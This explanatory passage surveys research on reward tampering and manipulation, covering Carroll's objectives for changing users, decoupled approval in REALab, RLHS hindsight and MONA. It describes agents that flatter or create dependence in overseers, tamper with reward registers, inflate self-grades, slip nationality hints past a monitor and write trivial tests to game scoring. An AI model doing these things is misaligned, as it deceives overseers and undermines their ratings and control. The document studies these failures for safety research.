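Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI system whose user can change. Two of the objectives correspond to the two judges in the manager example, several are compromises, and one is an attempt to satisfy everybody.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the person as they are at that step | Rewards changing people so that they give higher ratings later |
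| Final reward | For every step, the person as they end up | Gives no weight to what earlier selves thought of the influence |
| Initial reward | For every step, the person as they were at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | At each step, the person as they would have been without the AI | Rules out AI help in improving preferences, and can still reward influence |
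| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the AI must not alter how the person's preferences would have developed | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | For the next step only, the person as they are now | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and limits capability |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
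| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the AI | May permit only doing nothing |

Over ten weeks, the setup plan scores 92 by real-time reward, 99 by final reward and 65 by initial reward. Real-time reward matches the ordinary reinforcement learning rule. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

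For Bob, real-time reward makes exposure worthwhile from the third step onwards. Final reward makes it worthwhile even when the system looks only one step ahead, because Bob judges his conversion after it has happened. This matches the top right cell of the manager's table.

Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out as his ordinary self. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him that way and converts him back if he happens to recover. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. The assistant that gets the accounting course cancelled behaves the same way.

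Letting only a person's earlier self judge the system's actions can also lead the system to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He finds that he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because only the earlier Derek's ratings count.

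Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid both problems by relying on an estimate of how the person would have developed without the AI. The 2022 recommender study used a similar comparison when it estimated what users would have liked after random recommendations. Everitt and colleagues propose a related design, in which the agent follows the reward function that would have resulted if it had acted under a fixed, safe policy. In the grid world, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected its reward function, so it collects diamonds.

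This design accepts changes that would have happened anyway, but the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. The agent also has a reason to learn more about what the user would have wanted, and the design does not rule out unpleasant ways of finding out.

Changing the horizon does not solve the problem either. A longer horizon gives influence time to increase the system's reward, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it can also reveal the harms. Their example is clickbait, which briefly raises a user's engagement but then makes him lose trust in the recommendations. A recommender that looks further ahead stops serving the clickbait that a one-step recommender would keep serving. They say this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, the lost trust only discourages clickbait if it eventually lowers the ratings.

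ParetoUD (UD for "unambiguous desirability") permits a policy only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as having no AI. Among those policies, it looks for one that can't be made better for one self without making it worse for another. This allows influence that all the selves agree is good. In Bob's case, the two selves disagree so strongly that the system can only do nothing.

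Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk rewarding undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. A designer has to either add value only where nobody could object or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They assume the designer already knows everyone's preferences and how those preferences change, so better data would not remove the choice. They built small examples to show that each objective can fail, so the examples don't measure how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of changing selves.

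### Averaging over present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers people whose choices will change what they want, such as someone choosing a career that will shape their values. He argues that they should evaluate each option by a weighted average of their present and future preferences.

Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems in a draft paper on building agents that let people change the agents' goals. He imagines an agent that has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1 point. It can keep this goal and make 500 more, or switch to valuing staples at 10 points each and make 500 of those. By its present values, keeping the goal is worth 1,000 points and switching only 500, so a standard agent resists the change. But the future staple-maker would value the switch at 5,000. If present and future values get equal weight,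 switching is worth the average of 500 and 5,000, or 2,750, so the agent accepts the new goal.

The agent accepts the new goal because it awards so many points for each staple. As Goldstein points out, this is worrying, because an agent that averages in this way has an incentive to acquire goals that are easy to satisfy. If only people can change its goals, it has an incentive to manipulate them into doing so.

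The manager's ratings lead to the same difficulty. Suppose the original and dependent managers have equal weight. The setup action then averages 5.5 over one week, below flattery's 7, but 82 over ten weeks, above flattery's 70. Flattery would score higher over ten weeks only if the dependent manager's weight were below about 15%.

Pettigrew suggests giving a future self less weight the further its values are from one's present values. That would limit the assistant's gain from making the manager dependent. But it would also give less weight to the manager who had learned a great deal from a better accounting system, since a large improvement can change someone's values as much as a large corruption.

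### Letting people see how things turned out

The best experimental case for later judgement comes from *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), which studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the advice right after the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Training on such ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for raising false hopes.

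In their method, another language model simulates what happens after the conversation. If the shopper buys a television, for example, the simulation shows whether the television has the features he needs. The evaluator rates the chatbot only after seeing this outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can help even if it contains mistakes, as long as the chatbot's claims do not influence it. The chatbot then has no incentive to distort the predicted outcome.

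They trained small Llama models on simulated shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that did not meet his requirement. If the product did meet it, his score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price he paid, so the best possible score was 1.

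When trained on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B learned to please shoppers and mislead them. Most ratings were 5 out of 5, but the average score was −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight raised the score to 0.18, or to 0.12 when the chatbot's own weaker model simulated the outcomes. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The one trained with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

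Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. All participants rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the item.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Shopper's score | Regret rate |
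|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so asking these shoppers at the end of the conversation would not have shown which chatbot was misleading them. The second ratings differed clearly between the two. This is good evidence that seeing outcomes can correct an overseer's mistakes, at least in a simple shop. But the participants read replies prepared in advance, and language models supplied all the ratings used in training.

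A simulation also has to run long enough to reveal an action's consequences. Liang and colleagues show that if it stops after *N* steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most γᴺ⁺¹ times the range of possible rewards, divided by 1 − γ. If rewards range from 0 to 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a policy can earn at most 100 points in total, and the simulation needs 43 steps to bring the maximum error below 1 point. They acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough when an action has complicated long-term effects.

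In the experiment, the shopper gives his immediate rating after the chatbot has influenced him but before he knows the outcome. Learning the outcome helps him judge the chatbot because it corrects a false belief while his requirement stays the same. A shopper who needs 8K resolution still needs it when he discovers that his television lacks it. The dependent manager, by contrast, can know everything that happened after the setup week and still give it a 9, because the assistant changed what he relies on and hindsight can't restore his earlier standards.

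### The objection to hindsight

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues recommend against using hindsight for future systems with superhuman abilities. They accept that it addresses sycophancy, a single-step problem, but worry that it can bring back multi-step reward hacks. They consider it safer to rate actions by foresight and address problems like sycophancy in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking the agent's work.

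Their reasoning is that a delayed rating can include the ratings of later weeks. Suppose the manager waits until the end of week ten and then rates week one by adding up everything that followed. The setup week gets 92 and flattery gets 70. An agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the rating for week one, but that total leads it to take the setup action, as an agent maximizing future approval would.

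Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, and expect safety to fall as the approval depends more on real outcomes. At the safest end, the overseer imagines finishing the task themselves and approves an action only if it would help them do so. This is restrictive because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, without seeing what the agent does next.

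Further along the range, the overseer consults a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, and must then consider whether the predictor shares the overseer's aims. The next method simulates the rest of the task with the overseer choosing the remaining actions, and the one after that simulates it with the agent choosing them. At the far end, the overseer watches the real episode and calculates the same total as ordinary reinforcement learning, which removes any benefit of one-step training. In one experiment, reward hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes.

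Hindsight worked for Liang and colleagues in a setting where the chatbot could mislead a shopper but could not change his requirement or interfere with the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with agents that might do such things over many steps. The measured benefit of hindsight seems a good reason to use it for a shopping chatbot. But a good rating after the fact is much weaker evidence that an action was good when the agent can alter company records or make its overseer dependent on it.

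Overseers can also learn from outcomes while still rating each action only in advance. A manager who lost money by trusting last year's flattering reports can give a lower rating to the next proposal to write one. But this works only if his earlier experience has left his judgement sound. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodically retraining a system on a person's latest preferences may not undo lock-in, because the person may ask for more of the same. If the assistant made the manager dependent on it last year, he is already dependent when he rates its proposals this year.

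## Can an agent that seeks only current approval still tamper with its feedback?

Choosing the right judge does not help if the rating changes before it reaches the learning algorithm. Suppose the manager types each week's rating into a spreadsheet, and the algorithm reads it from there. One week, instead of a report, the assistant writes a script that adds 10 to whatever the manager types. The manager has received nothing useful, so he enters a 0, but the algorithm reads a 10, which is higher than the 7 a flattering report would have earned.

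An agent following the one-step rule will choose the script, because the script raises the rating for the same week in which the assistant wrote it. Setting γ to 0 only removes the reward for tampering that raises later ratings.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a simple version of this. (*Wireheading* means an agent manipulating its own reward signal.) Suppose a tampering action is always available and always produces the maximum reward of 1, while honest work produces at most *r* < 1. Then tampering now is better than working now by at least 1 − *r*, at every discount factor from 0 up to 1. The discount factor doesn't matter because the agent can tamper at every later step, whatever it does now.

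### A model of corrupted ratings

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem more generally, using a model called a *corrupt feedback MDP*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards in reinforcement learning. In the corrupt feedback version, the agent submits a *query* at each step, which is an action for the overseer to rate. The overseer answers truthfully, but the action the agent has just taken can affect how the answer is transmitted, so the learning algorithm may receive a different number.

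If the corruption can take any form, no learning method can work in general, as Tom Everitt and several co-authors proved in 2017. For example, if the spreadsheet replaces every rating with a 10, the ratings contain no information about what the manager thinks. Uesato and Kumar's team therefore assumed a simpler kind of corruption. Each state adds a fixed offset to the rating, whichever action the agent asked about:

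> observed approval = A(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s*′)

Here *k* is the action in the query, A(*s*, *k*) is the overseer's true approval of it, and *c*(*s*′) is the offset in the next state, *s*′. The offset is 10 if the script is running and 0 otherwise.

An ordinary learner asks about the action it has just taken, *a*. With γ at 0, it learns to choose the action that maximizes

> A(*s*, *a*) + the expected value of *c*(*s*′)

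The action affects both the overseer's approval and the corruption added to it, so the learner is rewarded for both. Tampering earns more reward on average whenever the expected offset it adds exceeds the true approval lost. In the spreadsheet example, the assistant gives up 7 points of true approval for a possible offset of 10, so running the script earns more on average if it works more than 70% of the time.

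### Asking about a different action

Getting the manager's rating before the assistant acts would prevent this, because the algorithm would record his low opinion of the script before the script could run. But the agent would have to wait for an answer at every step, which Uesato and colleagues consider impractical. Their alternative, *decoupled approval*, lets the overseer answer later:

1. In state *s*, the policy gives each possible action a probability.
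2. The agent draws an action *a* from these probabilities and takes it.
3. The agent independently draws an action *k* from the same probabilities and asks the overseer about it. The two draws may happen to match.
4. The world moves to its next state, which may corrupt the overseer's answer.
5. The algorithm uses the answer to make *k* more or less likely in future. The action that the agent took gets neither credit nor blame.

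The agent may still tamper during training, since it takes whatever action it draws. But the bonus from tampering now goes to whichever action the agent happened to ask about, so it doesn't favor tampering over other actions.

The version of the method with the simplest proof uses *policy gradients*, a family of algorithms that repeatedly adjust the network's weights in the direction that makes well-rated actions more likely. Let *w* stand for the weights and π(*k* | *s*) for the probability that the policy gives to *k* in state *s*. The update is

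> *w* ← *w* + α · (observed approval of *k*) · ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)

The last factor, ∇ log π(*k* | *s*), is the direction of weight change that makes *k* more likely, and α sets the size of the change. Ordinary one-step training uses the same formula with *k* equal to *a*.

Since the observed approval is the true approval plus the offset, the average update has two parts:

> E[A(*s*, *k*) · ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*(*s*′)] · E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)]

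The first part is what the agent would learn from uncorrupted ratings. The second part is 0, for two reasons:

- **The offset separates from the query.** The offset depends on the action taken, and the agent drew the query independently of that action. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages.
- **The directions cancel.** An action can only become more likely if others become less likely. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the directions add up to nothing. In symbols, π times ∇ log π equals ∇π, and the sum of ∇π over all actions is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1 and so has a gradient of 0.

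The first reason does not hold in ordinary training. The agent queries approval for the same action it takes, so large offsets coincide with the tampering action, and the algorithm reinforces that action.

This proof covers the average update. Uesato and colleagues could not prove that a large neural network trained this way always ends up with the best policy, but they proved convergence for a version based on Q-learning, in worlds small enough to list every state and action in a table. That version needs an extra correction for how often the agent asks about each action.

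### An offset of 10

Suppose an agent has only two actions, work and tampering, and currently chooses each half the time. The overseer rates work 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to the observed rating. The two independent draws give four equally likely cases:

| Action taken | Action asked about | True rating | Offset | Observed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Work | Tampering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
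| Tampering | Work | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ordinary feedback produces only the top and bottom rows, so the algorithm compares a score of 1 for work with 10 for tampering. With decoupled feedback, work averages 6 and tampering averages 5. This 1-point gap is the true difference, and it stays the same however often the agent tampers. If it tampered 90% of the time, the averages would be 10 and 9.

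The cancellation can be slow. If a single weight sets the log-odds of working, the decoupled updates in the four rows are 0.5, 0, 5.5 and −5, each multiplied by α. Their average is 0.25, the same as with uncorrupted ratings, whereas ordinary feedback gives −2.25. But the −5 update is 20 times the size of the average and has the wrong sign. The larger the offset, the more ratings the algorithm needs before the 1-point difference becomes clear, and ratings from people are expensive.

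Uesato and colleagues simulated a two-state world with these same numbers. They trained 100 agents with decoupled policy gradients and 100 ordinary one-step agents, all starting from random preferences. Of the decoupled agents, 95 favored the honest action more than 80% of the time, while none of the ordinary agents did. The other five decoupled agents had started with such a strong preference for tampering that they didn't explore enough to unlearn it.

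The experiments also included 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions, in which the corruptions were larger than the rewards. An agent counted as successful if it earned more than 80% of the true return that its simulated overseer could earn. Decoupled agents succeeded in every world, and ordinary one-step agents succeeded in 35% of them.

### When tampering raises only its own rating

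The proof fails if the size of the offset depends on the question. Suppose tampering adds 10 only when the agent asks about tampering. Work then gets 1 whatever the agent has done. Tampering gets 0 half the time and 10 half the time, an average of 5, so the decoupled algorithm reinforces tampering.

Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing*, and they think many real settings violate their assumption in this way. For example, an assistant might fill the manager's inbox with articles on the benefits of automatic scripts, which would raise his ratings of scripts without changing his ratings of reports.

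The failure also depends on how often the agent already tampers. If it does so with probability *p*, tampering averages 10*p* in this example, which is more than 1 only when *p* is above 10%. An agent that rarely tampers would therefore learn to tamper even less, whereas ordinary one-step feedback favors tampering from the first attempt. The threshold falls as the offset grows, and is 0.1% with an offset of 1,000. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a guarantee might hold when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but did not prove one.

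The assumption that the offset is the same for every query can fail without doing harm. When the manager becomes dependent on the assistant, his rating of a setup week rises from 2 to 9, while his rating of a flattering report rises from 7 to 10. The setup week won by 9 to 7 when he judged it afterwards, but with decoupled queries at even odds, flattery wins by 8.5 to 5.5. Flattery wins at any other odds too, because the manager prefers it to a setup week whether or not he is dependent.

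Decoupling would fail if dependence reversed the manager's preferences. If the dependent manager gave setup weeks a 10 and flattering reports only a 4, setup weeks would average 6 and flattering reports 5.5. Decoupling also cannot undo the manager's dependence once it has developed.

The method also makes overseers' work harder in other ways. They have to rate actions that nobody took, so they must imagine the results rather than observe them. This is hardest for small actions, such as a command to one motor of a robot. The proof also assumes that the overseer's approval is accurate. Decoupling protects sincere ratings from corruption but doesn't correct those that are wrong, including ratings from an overseer whom the agent has persuaded.

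In return, the overseer does not have to recognize tampering. In the example, tampering earns a 0 because it gets no work done, even though the manager may know nothing about the script. But if an action did the work and also tampered, he might rate it as highly as honest work, and decoupled training would then give the agent no reason to prefer either.

### Apples, doors and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world called REALab. The companion paper, *REALab* (2020), explains that standard simulations assume the agent cannot interfere with its rewards, which may be unrealistic when the rewards come from a human supervisor or a program within the agent's reach. In REALab, each rating passes through a *register*, a pair of blocks that store a number as the distance between them. If the agent pushes or throws a block, the number changes. Moving one block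 corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent controls a character who sees the world in first person and collects apples. Small apples, worth 1 point each, lie in a large room. A large apple worth 10 points is behind a locked door, which opens when the character stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

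The overseer was a neural network, not a person. The researchers had first trained it on the same task with secure rewards, until it could estimate how much total reward each action would lead to. It rated an action by comparing this estimate with the average for all available actions. The ratings therefore took long-term reward into account, and the network could supply them at every step for about 100 million steps. The ratings included no penalty for tampering.

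The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number in the register ever differed by more than 10 from the number the overseer had written there. The table shows how the agents behaved at the end of training. One agent received its rewards directly instead of through the register and serves as the ideal.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
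| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| One-step approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent learned to tamper and left most of the apples alone. The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidental collisions. Decoupling reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering to that rate. It cut the Q-learning agent's tampering by more than half, but not to the accidental rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well with neural networks than with a table.

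Most of the results are averages over only two training runs. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agent, whose rate varied by 20 points over three runs. The drop from 18% to 6% is therefore probably real, but the difference in return between those two agents (13.4 and 13.7) may not be.

The effect of the one-step horizon is harder to isolate. The standard agent, at 78%, used a form of Q-learning, so its closest match is the one-step Q-learning agent, at 26%. But the two also received different feedback. The standard agent learned from the points it earned by collecting apples, while the one-step agent had every action rated by a network that could already do the task. This better feedback may explain some of the drop.

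The one-step agents tampered only when they came across a register on their way to the apples. In one episode, the agent gathered apples until it reached a register, threw the blocks to get a high reading, then went back to the task. It didn't go looking for registers, because the steps towards one earned no extra approval. How often such an agent tampers therefore depends on whether the opportunities lie along the route the overseer approves of. If they are all far away, a one-step agent may never learn to tamper, even without decoupling.

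Each step in Unlock Door is a small movement, so an agent can do little to a register unless it is already next to one. Uesato and colleagues expected real overseers to rate much larger actions, such as an instruction that sets off a long series of movements, because these are easier to judge. One such action could include crossing the room and moving the blocks. The weekly reports have the same problem, since an agent could easily write a script within a week. Decoupling is therefore more important when steps are larger.

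Decoupling made no visible difference on a second task, Seek-Avoid, in which the agent collects some objects and avoids others. This time, the researchers penalized tampering when they trained the overseer network, which needed access to both the true and the observed rewards. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while the one-step agents, decoupled or not, each tampered in at most 3%. An overseer trained without this penalty often tampered when it performed the task itself, and so did agents trained on its ratings. Decoupling may therefore be unnecessary if the overseer can recognize tampering and penalizes it heavily enough.

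Relying on recognizing tampering is also risky. When the researchers used a separately trained detector to penalize the standard agent for tampering, the agent learned to tamper in ways the detector missed.

### Tests with language models

No published work appears to have tested decoupled approval on a language model. Research has only recently put language models in the corrupted-reward setting at all. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gives them a verified record of a reward channel and asks them to diagnose whether something has corrupted the channel, and it reports no earlier work that put a language model in this position. It tests whether a model can detect corruption, whereas decoupled approval is meant to make detection unnecessary.

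Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment they consider conceptually related. Their agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality. A second model, which did not change during training, then accepted or rejected each applicant after reading only the rewritten text. The rewrite received the same score as that decision. In this artificial data set, nationality always predicted the right answer, so a rewrite that revealed it would score well.

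A different model made the decision, so the agent was not preparing rewards for its own later steps. The agent still learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the second model's decisions came to depend on those hints. The agent's rating still depended on the results of its own action, which decoupled approval guards against.

Other experiments show language models tampering within a single response. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model can write to the program that scores its solutions, so it can corrupt the scorer and get a high score for a wrong answer. This set-up is deliberately artificial so that reward hacking is easy to study. The paper points out that for ordinary coding systems, removing write access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening in the model's internals. Designers who can secure the feedback channel this way have less need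 for decoupling.

Sometimes a model helps produce its own feedback. Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer a question and then grade their own answer from 0 to 1. In one condition, the reward was this grade, while in another, the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. Each update used only the reward for the current response, so this was one-step training.

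The effect was largest when the models wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories, where the outside measure of accuracy was overlap with a reference summary. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Training on the outside measure without self-grading raised accuracy to about 0.20. A model can also tamper while still doing the task, as Mistral did when it answered about 75% of arithmetic questions correctly and still inflated its grades.

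Africa and Ting call the condition with outside rewards "decoupled" because the model's grade no longer counts. They do not mean that the model gets feedback on an independently drawn action, as in REALab. The REALab method would not obviously help a model that grades itself, because a high grade raises the reward of the one response it belongs to, and the proof fails in this self-aggrandizing case.

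Removing the grade from the reward reduced the inflation but did not end it. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades were the reward, and by about 0.55 when they were not. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining gap to overconfidence the models had anyway. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades for another reason, if it expected people to use them to decide whether to deploy it.

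## How can training on one step at a time produce useful long-term plans?

One-step training can teach an agent to prepare for the future if the overseer's ratings already take the future into account. Suppose the assistant has a three-week job, and nothing it does affects the manager's judgement. The company's figures are a mess, so a report based on them is worth only 5 points to the company. If the assistant spends the first week cleaning up the figures instead, that week produces nothing the company can use, but each later report is worth 9. A setup action also leads to a poor week followed by better ones, but cleaning up the figures really does benefit the company.

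If the manager rates each week only by what that week produces, a one-step assistant writes three ordinary reports, worth 15 points in total. It never cleans up the figures, although doing so would raise the total to 18. If he instead rates each week by everything he expects to come of it, he gives cleaning up an 18 and an ordinary report a 15, so the assistant cleans up first. This begins a three-week plan, even though the training algorithm never adds ratings from different weeks together.

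In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-reward". They also mention imitation, which by itself can produce something like planning. A language model trained to predict one word at a time still writes coherent paragraphs, because it has copied the patterns of people who plan.

### Ratings as values and advantages

Reinforcement learning researchers call the 18 and the 15 *values*. The value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the alternatives. The clean-up has an advantage of 0 and the ordinary report −3, measured against the best option available.

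People often give foresighted feedback without being asked to. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier research that found this foresight in human feedback and trained agents on it one step at a time. In TAMER, a method developed by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, an agent learns to predict a human trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction. COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the feedback as an advantage, a measure of how much an action improves on what the agent usually does. A trainer praises an action less once the agent does it reliably.

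*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox et al., 2024) applies the idea to preferences. Developers often show people two examples of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a scoring function to the answers. If people judge by how well the agent used its opportunities, the fitted function describes advantages. A developer who mistakes it for a reward function may then add up scores that already account for future rewards.

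A two-week version of the job shows what can go wrong. Two ordinary reports are worth 10 points, while a clean-up followed by a good report is worth 9, so the assistant should leave the figures alone. Suppose the manager rates each week by its value:

| First week | Rating in week one | Rating in week two | Sum of ratings | Real worth to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
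| Clean-up | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

An assistant following the one-step rule compares 10 with 9 and writes the report. An assistant that adds up the ratings compares 15 with 18 and cleans up the figures, which is worth one point less to the company. Its sum counts the second week's report twice, once as part of the first week's rating and once on its own. Over ten weeks, the sum would count the last report ten times and the first only once, so the assistant would favor plans that put off useful work.

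Advantages don't cause this error. In the two-week job, the report has an advantage of 0 in week one and the clean-up has −1. In week two, the best action scores 0 whatever came before, so the totals are correctly ordered at 0 and −1. But this depends on the manager always giving the best action a 0. If he adds 2 points to every rating, an assistant that adds up the ratings gains 2 points for each week it can make the job last. The one-step assistant compares options within a single week, so the extra 2 points don't change its choice.

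### Converting approval into reward

Value ratings and rewards are two ways of writing down the same information, and a formula converts one into the other. If M(*s*, *a*) is the overseer's approval of action *a* in state *s*, the equivalent reward is

> R(*s*, *a*) = M(*s*, *a*) − γ · max M(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is the highest approval that any action *a*′ could get there. The formula subtracts from an action's rating the part that belongs to later steps. In the two-week job, with γ at 1, the report's reward is 10 − 5 = 5 and the clean-up's is 9 − 9 = 0, which are the amounts that each week's work contributes. In the last week there is nothing to subtract, so the reward equals the rating.

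An agent that maximizes its total of these rewards makes the same choices as a one-step agent that maximizes M. We can also convert reward back into approval by adding the best total still obtainable afterwards to each week's reward. Perfect approval and perfect reward therefore contain the same information, so an agent need not lose any ability by giving up the long rule if its overseer can supply perfect approval.

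The formula weakens one argument for one-step training, because it works for any approval function, including a mistaken one. If the manager rated the two-week clean-up 12 instead of 9, the one-step assistant would wrongly choose it. The converted reward for that week would be 3, and an assistant adding up converted rewards would make the same mistake. The equivalence assumes that the agent cannot influence the numbers. Once it can change the manager or the feedback channel, the two rules diverge in the ways described earlier.

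In practice, the two methods differ in who has to predict an action's later effects. With rewards, the manager can score each report when he sees it, and the algorithm has to work out that the clean-up made the later ones better. With approval, he has to recognize in week one that the clean-up will improve later reports. This is more work, and he may not be able to do it for difficult tasks. A developer usually couldn't avoid the problem by using the formula, because finding the highest-rated next action is impractical when an action can be any page of text.

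The two kinds of feedback also tend to fail differently. Suppose the manager mistakenly gives 10 points for every week in which the company's dashboard shows no errors. An assistant trained on the return has a reason to spend several weeks disabling the error reports, even if he would have objected to the work each week. If he has to approve each week's work separately, the plan needs his approval at every stage. This protects him less if he bases his approval on a prediction of what the dashboard will show. He might then foresee an error-free dashboard, fail to see how the assistant will bring it about, and approve the first step. Much of the disagreement over one-step training is about whether overseers can rate difficult work well without relying on predictions like this.

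### The two parts of MONA's reward

MONA keeps the immediate reward and adds an estimate of the future to it. At each step, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

> *r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

The first part, *r*ᴵ, is the *instantaneous reward* for what the action achieves at once. The second, *r*ᴬ, is *foresight approval*, the overseer's far-sighted rating of the action. In the first week of the three-week job, an ordinary report gets 5 + 10 and the clean-up gets 0 + 18. Farquhar and colleagues say that the two parts can be hard to separate in practice, and that a designer may ask for one score that covers both.

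Two proven results describe how good the resulting agent can be. If the approval reward *r*ᴬ is the value of continuing in the best possible way, the agent's policy is optimal for the original task. Few overseers know the best way to continue, so the second result is more useful. If *r*ᴬ is the value of continuing as some expert would, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

The manager can serve as the expert. Suppose he would never think to clean up the figures and would instead write three ordinary reports, worth 15 in total. He can still see that someone with clean figures could write two reports worth 9 each, so he gives the clean-up an approval of 18. The assistant cleans up the figures and earns 18, which is 3 more than the manager, or an assistant that imitated him, would have earned.

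The agent improves on the expert one step at a time, so it can't learn some plans. Suppose a ten-week job includes a clean-up that takes two weeks and is useless if left half-finished. Finishing it would be worth 72 points, compared with 50 for ten ordinary reports. But if the manager assumes that he would go back to writing reports after the first week, he gives that week no credit for the future benefit, and the assistant never starts. For it to start, he has to foresee that it will finish the clean-up.

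The estimate can come from a person, a trained model or a formula, and the agent may explain its action before the overseer rates it. MONA's ban on hindsight also rules out some popular automatic methods of scoring steps, such as having a model complete a solution many times from a given step and counting the attempts that reach the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues describe the banned scores as "reverse-engineered from outcomes".

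The method needs only a small change to an ordinary training algorithm. The agent works through whole episodes as usual. The developers then split each episode into separate steps, add the approval to each step's reward if it is not already included, and run the normal update as if each step were a complete episode. A later success therefore never makes an earlier action more likely.

### Two experiments with the same rewards

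Farquhar and colleagues tested this on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. Each task has two steps, and the first shapes what the agent can achieve in the second. Both training methods used the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the score from the second.

| Step | Score for that step | What ordinary training adds |
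|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program | A grader's score for valid and correct tests | The program's score |
| Write the program | Share of the agent's own tests passed, less a penalty for length | Nothing |
| Summarize a loan application | A penalty for referring to nationality | The decision's score |
| Accept or reject the loan | +1 for the recorded answer, −1 for the other | Nothing |

The scores for tests and summaries serve as foresight approval, because good tests and unbiased summaries matter only for their effect on later steps. Neither score is a thorough estimate of the future. The grader isn't told to check whether the tests cover the whole problem, and the loan monitor checks the summary for only one fault.

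### Writing tests, then code

In the coding task, the agent reads a programming problem in plain English and writes ten unit tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then writes the program. The task imitates a situation in which developers can't fully check an agent's work and need its help to measure success. The agent can make its second step easier by writing tests that are correct but trivial. Ordinary training encourages this because the score for the tests counts only a tenth as much as the score for the program.

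The researchers trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. They judged the programs by running them on reliable tests that were not used in training.

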